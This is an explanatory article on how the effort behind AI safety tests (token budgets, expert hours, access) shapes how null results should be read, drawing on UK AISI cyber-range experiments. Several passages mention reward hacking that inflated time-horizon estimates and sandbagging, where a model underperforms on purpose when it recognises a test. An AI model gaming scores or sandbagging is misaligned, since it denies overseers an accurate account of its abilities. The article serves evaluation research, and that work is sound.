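# Why reporting the effort spent on safety testing matters for interpreting results

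## What a safety test result says, and why it depends on effort

An AI safety evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Testers may check whether a model can break into a simulated company network, whether it misleads the person supervising it, or whether they can persuade it to explain how to grow a pathogen. AI developers run such tests before they release a model and describe them in a system card, the report that accompanies the release (some companies call it a model card or a model report). Government institutes, nonprofits and hired specialists also run their own tests, often at a developer's invitation.

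Many evaluations end in a null result, meaning that the testers looked for an ability, behaviour or weakness and did not find it. The model may lack it, or the testers may have stopped too soon to find it. Which explanation is more plausible depends largely on the effort that went into the test: person-hours, expertise, computing budget, calendar time, sample size, money and access to the model. An effort disclosure is a statement of that effort alongside the result.

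### The claims a test may support

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluations support into capability, safeguard performance and comparison. Each type of claim needs a different kind of test.

A capability claim concerns what a model can do when somebody tries to get the best out of it. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools such as a command line, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples), or repeated attempts from which the tester keeps the best. Much of it goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the relevant parts stayed available. A tester whose harness lacked that feature would have measured weaker performance.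 The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, does research on elicitation, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

A safeguard claim is about how well a model's safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers attack them, usually by looking for a jailbreak, which is a wording or procedure that gets past them. A model with a dangerous ability can still be fit for release if its safeguards hold, so capability claims and safeguard claims need separate tests. A refusal is the outcome of interest in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides the ability the tester wants to measure.

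A comparison claim is about how models rank, so it requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses. The nonprofit evaluator METR does this when it estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Equal conditions make the ranking fair, but a harness that works tolerably for every model may not be the best one for any of them, and scores can then fall well below what each model could reach. A reader who treats a comparison score as a ceiling is therefore making a different claim, which the test was not set up to support.

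### The kinds of effort

| Kind of effort | In an AI test | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours and expertise | The hours testers spend devising attacks or improving the harness, and what they know about the subject | A locksmith with a free week opens doors that a passer-by with ten minutes does not |
| Computing budget | Often a token budget: the most text, counted in tokens (word fragments), that a model may process in one attempt | An exam candidate gets one sheet of scratch paper, or a whole pad |
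| Calendar time | The days between first access to the model and the deadline for results | A surveyor who visits a house on one dry afternoon misses the leak in the roof |
| Sample size | The number of tasks, prompts and repeated runs | A grocer cuts open one apple from the crate, or thirty |
| Money | What testers can pay for model use, specialists and rewards for successful attacks | A small reward for a lost dog brings out a few neighbours, a large one the whole town |
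| Access level | What testers may use and see, from ordinary queries to versions without safeguards, reasoning traces (the model's written intermediate steps), weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and internal documents | A mechanic may drive the car round the block, or may also open the bonnet |

More of one testing resource does not always make up for a shortage of another. Testers with a large budget can buy tokens and hire specialists, but they cannot learn in a weekend what they would learn from three weeks of failed attacks. They also cannot see a reasoning trace that the developer withholds, however many hours they work.

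### Why success and failure weigh differently

If a model genuinely breaks into the test network even once, it has that ability, however little work the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound because the model can do at least this much and possibly more. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because another team with a better harness might succeed. Barnett and Thiergart's example is GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. With a new harness from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

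Successes need checking too, because a model may get credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking) or may have seen the answers in its training data (contamination). OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Testers can check successes by reviewing runs they already have, but a null result leaves open whether the model would have succeeded in runs that nobody made.

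METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation distinguish "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task. Examples include a harness that cuts off the end of the instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unspent. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. Some failures fall in between, because a correction that helps on one task does harm on another. When testers put in little effort, most failures can be spurious, and the score then mostly reflects the state of the testers' software. METR therefore wants evaluators to fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and to state at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR acknowledges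 that it based this scheme on experience with models and that no experiment has confirmed the categories.

In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that developers' safety plans assume, without saying so, that if evaluators cannot make a model do well on the test tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. They want developers to state and defend that assumption. They think a failed elicitation is not, by itself, strong evidence that the ability is absent. They are right that it isn't proof, but their claim about evidence is too sweeping, because failed attempts vary enormously in how likely they were to reveal the ability if the model had it.

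### How much a null result should change a reader's mind

A short formula makes the dependence exact. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the ability exists. Let q be the probability that this test, with this much effort, would reveal the ability if it exists. Assume also that the test never reports an ability that is absent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the ability exists after a null result:

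p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the ability is there and the test missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the ability is absent.

Suppose p = 0.3, so that 300 of 1,000 models have the ability. A light test with q = 0.2 catches 60 of them and misses 240. The 700 models without the ability also come back clean, so 240 of the 940 clean results come from models with the ability. That is a probability of about 0.26, barely below the 0.30 the reader started with. A thorough test with q = 0.9 catches 270 and misses 30, so only 30 of 730 clean results come from models with the ability, or about 0.04. A system card could report a clean result from either test in the same words, that the model did not show the ability.

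The US Navy applied this reasoning in 1968 when it searched for the lost submarine Scorpion. It divided the sea into squares and gave each square a probability of holding the wreck. It also used the depth of the water to estimate the chance that a search of the square would find a wreck lying there. A search that found nothing therefore lowered the probability that the wreck was in that square much more in shallow water than in deep water.

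AI testers seldom know q, the probability that their procedure will find an ability the model has. They can measure it directly with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and counting how often the procedure finds it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate. METR recommends trying the procedure on a familiar model, or on a "password-locked" one, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Even a measured q can overstate how well the test works, because a model that recognises an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to catch than the reference model was.

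When q has not been measured, the reported testing effort is the reader's main evidence about it. A reader who knows that two generalists spent three days testing with ordinary query access can at least estimate that q is low for an ability that takes specialists weeks to draw out. Without those details, a negative result gives the reader no basis for estimating q.

Assuming no false alarms works well when the question is whether an ability exists, but less well for questions of degree, such as whether safeguards are acceptably strong, because a determined attacker sometimes beats good safeguards too. Kaur handles this with two rates, the chance that a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign beats 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies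 the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead beats 85% of acceptable models, the same failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against other models, which testers like to quote, therefore does not by itself make a failure against this one informative.

### What a run of failures rules out

When a test consists of repeated tries and all of them fail, the success rate can be bounded without assuming a prior probability. If each try succeeds independently with probability r, the probability that all n tries fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 26% after 10 failures in 10 tries and 1% after 300 failures in 300 tries. For large n, it is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

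Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to interpret reports that a drug caused no harm. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, explain that if none of 300 trial participants has a particular adverse effect, it could still occur in as many as 1 in 100 patients. They say that readers of any report of zero events should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The bound accounts only for the number of patients. Thoroughness matters just as much, because trials that use checklists and active monitoring record substantially more adverse effects than trials that wait for patients to report them.

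Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, which still allows more than 5,000 harmful answers per million such requests. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Clean results on benchmarks of ordinary size are therefore good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. A clean run on 520 prompts shifts the odds toward a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but toward 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. The catastrophic harms that worry regulators may well be rare.

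The bound also covers only the setup tested. The success rate r belongs to a particular model in a particular harness, with a given token budget and set of prompts, and it can change when any of these changes. GPT-4 Turbo's rate, for example, rose from 5% to 71% with the model held fixed. Test prompts may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without some argument that links test prompts to real ones, zero failures on the test prompts put no limit on the failure rate for real prompts.

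The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. Many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial when each message is shaped by the reply to the last.

Even a sound bound on an AI agent's chance of success in a single attempt may tell us little about its chance over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task outside the test is at most 1% over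 as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent does no better at any step outside the test than it could from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test cannot check.

Testers must also decide when to stop. An ordinary confidence limit assumes that they fixed the number of runs in advance, but a developer under time pressure will check the results as they come in and stop once they are good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a limit that stays valid under repeated checking. It limits the chance that the next session will bring a type of failure not seen in any earlier session. That chance can only fall as testing goes on, so a developer can set a tolerance beforehand and test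 until the limit drops below it. The developer can then report the limit instead of just claiming to have tested enough, though it applies only to sessions that resemble the expected use or differ from it in a known way.

### Cost per success and the threat actor

A low success rate may still be a serious finding if attempts are cheap. The expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs at $60 a run costs $1,200 per success on average. That amount pays for 20 runs, which produce at least one success about 64% of the time. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success must budget for 59 runs, or $3,540. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success alongside the success rate wherever they can measure success over repeated attempts.

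The same division gives a minimum cost per success when every run fails. Ten failed runs at $60 each are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so a success might cost as little as about $230. Three hundred failed runs, which cost the testers $18,000, raise that minimum to about $6,000. The calculation assumes an attacker who can recognise a success and keep trying undetected. That is realistic for much computer crime, where attackers know whether they got in, but much less so for a novice who cannot tell whether a laboratory recipe is correct.

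Whether $1,200 is a little or a lot depends on the threat actor. This is the person or group whose misuse a test should anticipate, with the skill and resources that the testers assume for them. AISI notes that threat actors differ in their technical ability to elicit a model's best work, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing. Whether the testers' effort is adequate therefore depends on how it compares with the threat actor's.

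A red team is a group that attacks a system in order to test it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, treats the red team as a stand-in for real adversaries. The team's failure is reassuring if it is more capable than they are. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people, and more skill per person, than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the model. But it would be outmatched by the whole community of people who modify openly published models. Testing with less or more effort than real adversaries would use distorts the result. OpenAI warns that a test with simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompting, and that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is.

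Testers can make up for smaller numbers with better access. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. If evaluators with this access fail, outsiders without it probably will too. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Even if the weights stay private, the advantage is doubtful against a state, whose capabilities are mostly secret.

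The assurance from a safety test also weakens over time, because attackers keep working after the testers have finished and better harnesses keep appearing. Redwood Research proposes that developers repeat the evaluation as methods improve, which helps as long as they keep the model on their own servers and can still change or withdraw it.

The reasoning so far applies to human adversaries. Comparing labour and skills does not settle whether a model might act dangerously of its own accord, because the model may have abilities that no tester knows how to draw out, or may deliberately underperform during the test. Redwood Research calls how well elicitation works in this case "a messy empirical question".

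## How token budgets changed the UK AI Security Institute's results

An AI agent works in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, gets the outcome and repeats. Each turn uses tokens, and an evaluator has to decide when to stop. Most evaluators cap tokens, turns, hours or spending. A cap keeps tests affordable and gives every model the same allowance, but a run that reaches it counts as a failure, even if the model was one step from the answer. For years this rarely changed results, because agents lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes, and stopped making progress well before the tokens ran out. In 2026 AISI published a series of experiments in which the cap made a large difference.

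### The study with Irregular

The series began in March with AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private computer-security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than evaluators usually gave. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's harness included a tool that condensed earlier work, and Irregular's did something similar.

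The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models could not solve those tasks. Older and newer models both improved with more tokens, but the newer ones improved more.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds three points, going from 25 to 50 million also adds about three but costs 25 times as much. Even at the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid only about $10 a run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

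The study had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's, although models in the same type of harness differed in how much they gained. The study covered only security tasks, and AISI noted that METR's results suggested the gains might not extend to all software engineering.

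### Longer runs on simulated networks

Most of these tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires many steps in sequence. To test whether agents can complete such sequences, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through on its own. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on two ranges. The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

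Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. To get this gain, the operator needed only the money to keep the agent running, whereas most other kinds of elicitation require someone who knows how to improve a prompt or a harness.

The choice of model mattered even more. At 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, but the remaining steps are long, so it had covered only about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers estimated a human expert would need. AISI now estimates about 20 hours for the same range, and time horizons are based on human times that are also estimates. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged less than 1.5 steps.

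In April AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a cap of 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 at the same budget, and was still improving when the tokens ran out.

The small number of repeats limits what can be concluded from these figures. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, which is not evidence that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Results at high token budgets can also come from fewer runs than results at low budgets. For three of the older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs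 between 10 million and 100 million. It ran GPT-4o only to 10 million tokens, so the chart doesn't show how that model would have performed with more.

In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and the test had barely measured that ability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a month later, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Because the model had changed, the later success doesn't prove that the April version could have completed Cooling Tower. But anyone who took the April failure as reassurance about industrial systems could have relied on it for only a few weeks.

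### The sweep across several fields

Both studies left open whether large budgets matter outside computer security. AISI's *More compute, more capability* addresses this question with tests in security, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The researchers recorded how each model's results changed as they raised the budget, instead of scoring it once at a fixed budget, and they call the result a capability curve. On several charts, each point shows the share of attempts that had succeeded by the time they had used a given number of tokens. One set of long runs therefore gives the result for every smaller budget too, provided the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

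Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, performance rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. TerminalBench scores kept rising even at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. This weakens the earlier doubt about software engineering but doesn't remove it, because the results come from particular benchmarks.

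HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, was the exception, because every model reached a plateau within its usual budget. Readers can therefore treat an ordinary-budget HealthBench score as close to the best that model and harness will do, but they can't assume the same of a score on a security test. AISI thinks feedback explains the difference. An agent that writes code can run it, see the error and try again, and an agent attacking a network soon finds out whether something worked. When feedback is weak or absent, an agent has little to guide its corrections, even with tokens to spare. This explanation fits the results, but AISI still lists where extra computing reliably helps, and why, among its open questions.

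### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

A task that takes a person longer usually takes an agent more tokens. AISI found this on 78 of its own security tasks and on 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, the researchers took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it, and plotted its token count against the time a skilled human would need. The token count rose roughly in proportion to human time. Because they used only the run with the fewest tokens, wasteful agents cannot be the whole explanation, and longer tasks seem to require more tokens at minimum.

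A fixed cap therefore lowers scores more on tasks that need more tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million, a task that needs 200,000 tokens gets a full attempt, while a task that needs 10 million cannot succeed however capable the model is. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Every score on that range at 10 million was bound to show zero complete attacks, which reflected the budget as much as the models' ability.

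The relationship is loose, with wide variation from task to task. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. Under this rule, token use rises much faster than in the nearly proportional relationship AISI reports for the two sets of tasks. A working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, but the number of tokens increases at least 100,000 times. The finding that long tasks need more tokens is well supported, but the rule of thumb is too rough for choosing a budget.

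An evaluator or attacker can make up for a low token cap by trying many times only if each short attempt has some chance of success. In the March study, AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Fifty million tokens would also be enough for 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every task had an independent 5% chance of being solved on each short attempt, 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, more than the single long run. But the 5% may instead mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and that the other nineteen need more than 2 million tokens. In that case, 25 short attempts would still solve only one task in twenty. The evidence on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens suggests that the hardest tasks are closer to the second case. Repeated attempts at a low cap are therefore useful for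 measuring how reliably a model does short tasks, but not very useful for measuring how it does on long ones.

### How the budget changes time horizons and their trend

If a token cap rules out the longest tasks, it must also shorten the estimated time horizon. AISI measured this effect on its narrow security tasks, using the horizon at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models at the time of the study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours.

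The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI had earlier estimated, at 2.5 million tokens per task, that security time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before the sweep, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The two figures cover different periods, so combining them gives only a rough idea of the scale. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. With a 60% steeper trend, it would double about every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold in a year.

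The trend steepens because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A low cap has little effect on an old model, which would have stalled anyway, but it stops a new model while it is still making progress. Scores for the most capable models then bunch together, making progress look slower than it is. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

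Scores measured under a low token cap can still be useful for comparing models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined how far models with openly published weights trail the best closed ones. The researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so that they could compare the results with older ones. When they ran the full set of 96 tasks at 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models. The low cap was good enough for that comparison, although it would have understated what the strongest models could do.

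### Reading a curve that is still rising

If a curve flattens well before the cap, more tokens in the same harness would probably add little. If it is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound, and the true figure might be higher by an unknown amount.

A model's results can improve with a larger token budget while the dangerous outcome remains a long way off. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones at 10 million tokens and 16 at 100 million, a gain of about 6 steps for ten times the budget. If that rate continued, the model would need about 380 times more tokens to average all 32 steps, or about 38 billion per run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so a 38-billion-token run would cost about $32,000.

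The $32,000 figure is unreliable because extending a line to hundreds of times the largest budget tested is guesswork. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model may pass ten quickly and then get stuck on one, and an average of 16 can hide a few runs that got much further. The slope is more useful for smaller budget increases. It suggests that doubling the budget would probably add about two steps, and it shows that 16 steps is not the most Opus 4.6 can do.

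Curves usually plot the token budget on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal distance multiplies the budget by the same amount. The last centimetre before the cap may represent more tokens than everything to its left. A stretch that looks short and flat may therefore represent substantial testing effort, and a small rise there may have taken many tokens.

### One model, two budgets and one threshold

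AISI reports that one recent frontier model had an 80% time horizon on security tasks of around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. Suppose a developer had a hypothetical safety policy that called for stronger protections once that horizon reached two hours. An evaluator using the smaller budget would place the model at about a third of the threshold, while one using the larger budget would place it at about double, even though both had measured correctly.

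The table includes a point in between, calculated by assuming that each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Its costs use a rate of 85 cents per million tokens, based on AISI's price for Opus 4.6.

| Token budget | Rough cost of an attempt | 80% time horizon | Compared with the two-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2 | 40 minutes | One third |
| 16 million | $13 | 2 hours (interpolated) | Equal |
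| 50 million | $43 | 4 hours | Double |

A reader who sees only "40 minutes" would think there was a comfortable margin. Stating the budget shows that the margin applies only to attackers who spend no more than about $2 per attempt. Almost any attacker can spend $13, so for practical purposes the model has crossed the threshold. The price for this model may differ, but it would have to be many times higher to change that conclusion.

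The low-budget report would have supported a finding of "below threshold" if it had shown that the horizon was already flat between, say, 500,000 and 2.5 million tokens, or if the policy had specified 2.5 million tokens and given a reason for that number. When a policy sets a threshold without stating a budget, whoever sets the token cap partly determines the outcome.

### The December 2026 test

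By the autumn, AISI needed a harder range. Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt.

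Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

At these costs, a $60 cap would have turned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes into failures, although the same cap would have been enough for every AISI run in the March study. A cap of $400 or a time limit of 40 hours would have done the same to GPT-6 Astra. The report could then have described GPT-6 Astra as an unreliable attacker on hardened networks, even though it succeeded every time it was allowed to finish.

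Twelve successes in twelve runs establish, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions, some of which favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the most important ones. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is a lower bound on what the models can do from inside such a network, and it does not show how often they would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

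Other conditions made the task harder for the models. They had no internet access. The range was smaller than most corporate networks, so there was less to search, but there were also fewer ways in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the researchers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right choice for a capability test, but the results therefore do not show what a member of the public could get the released models to do.

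GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the weakest evidence of the three results. According to Thesis9, AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even if it had failed twelve times, its success rate could be as high as 22% at the budget used, and the failures would set no limit on its success rate at a larger budget. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is much weaker on this range than the Astra models, but not that it cannot solve the range.

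### Can a budget be too large?

OpenAI's warning that too large a budget can exaggerate a risk is fair. An evaluator with government funding can keep an agent running long after most criminals would have given up. If the tokens for an attack cost more than hiring a human expert, or more than the attacker could hope to gain, the model can carry out the attack but adds little to the danger. A headline score from such a test could lead a developer to restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

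Publishing the whole curve largely answers this. A reader who thinks 100 million tokens is unrealistic can look up the result at 5 million, but could not work out the rest of the curve from the low-budget result alone. Some developers have begun to do something similar. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does on a problem, rather than giving a single score.

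To decide which point on the curve matters, evaluators can compare the cost per success with what the threat actor can afford. In the March study, AISI and Irregular calculated this cost at a range of budgets on their difficult tasks. It was high when the cap was low, because almost nothing succeeded. It fell as the cap rose, then went up again because the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless path. An attacker who cares about money would choose a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success. A score measured at a much larger budget mainly applies to attackers for whom money hardly matters, such as states.

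By this test, the budgets in AISI's experiments were not extravagant. Anybody could afford the average of $10 a run, and somebody who hopes to profit from breaking into a company could afford $168. Prices are also falling. In July, AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that was released five months after Opus 4.5 and performed about as well on narrow security tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A token budget that an attacker can't afford today may be affordable within months, on a model that no company can monitor.

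The objection is stronger when it concerns detection instead of money. Extra tokens help largely because they let an agent make mistakes, notice them and try again. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and even Zero Energy had nobody to respond. On a network with an alert security team, each additional hour of trial and error would give the agent another chance to get caught. The gains between 10 million and 100 million tokens might then shrink, but no published curve shows by how much. AISI intends to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and running those at several token budgets would show whether the gains shrink and by how much.

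### The expense of large budgets and the search for a sufficient one

A single long run is cheap, but an evaluation needs many. At the March average of $10, five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow tasks would cost about $4,800 per model. Ten runs on a range at Opus 4.6's price cost $850. These sums are small for a government institute, but confidence in a null result costs much more. The 300 failed runs needed to put a success rate below 1% would cost roughly $25,000 for one model in one harness on one range. Token budgets are also rising. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it.

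Time can be harder to find than money. Constantin reports that AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. It could fit in twelve long runs only by running several at once. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, only two consecutive runs would have fit in those four days. Long runs are also easily interrupted. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early.

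AISI therefore wants to find the smallest budget that still gives a trustworthy answer, which it calls the "minimum informative budget". It is trying to define this by checking whether larger budgets still let a model complete harder tasks. Where they don't, as on HealthBench, evaluators don't need to spend more. On the security ranges, the strongest models were still improving at the largest budgets AISI had tried, so it could conclude only that a sufficient budget would be larger. The minimum will also need revising for each new generation of models, and perhaps for each better harness.

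AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget performance from runs with smaller token budgets. The steady gain per doubling makes this look feasible, but such predictions may miss differences that appear only later in a task. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled while Opus 4.6 continued. Anyone forecasting from the early part of the two curves would have expected the models to perform equally well. AISI could not tell from the curves whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security knowledge for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

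## How hours of expert work changed results

Evaluations use expert time as well as tokens, and the effect of that time depends on how the experts spend it. Engineers who work on a harness usually raise the model's measured ability. Reviewers who read transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, may lower it. When experts attack a model's safeguards, the result is how long they need to break through.

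### Two weeks of work on a harness

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two weeks of concentrated elicitation to get better security results from an unnamed leading model. The team improved the agent's command-line tool, added known attack patterns to its instructions, and reorganised the harness so that the agent handled long tasks better. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. According to the chart's caption, the baseline was AISI's own previous best harness, so even results from a harness that specialists had already worked on understated the model's ability.

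The new harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed. Someone without two weeks to spare could have reached 25% with the old harness by buying nearly eight times as many tokens. Which option is cheaper depends on the number of runs and the cost of each. Suppose the harness work costs $10,000 and saves 87% of the tokens on every kind of task. If a run in the old harness costs $2, the work pays for itself after about 5,700 runs. If a run costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, it pays for itself after about 70. A small-time criminal would probably buy the tokens, while a group planning many long attacks would do better to build the harness.

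Attackers can also use harnesses built by others. AISI measured the benefit of doing so on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, by comparing the strongest model in a minimal harness with the strongest model in the best harness from outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, but AISI cannot tell whether harnesses now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference, or developers have yet to build good harnesses for the newest models.

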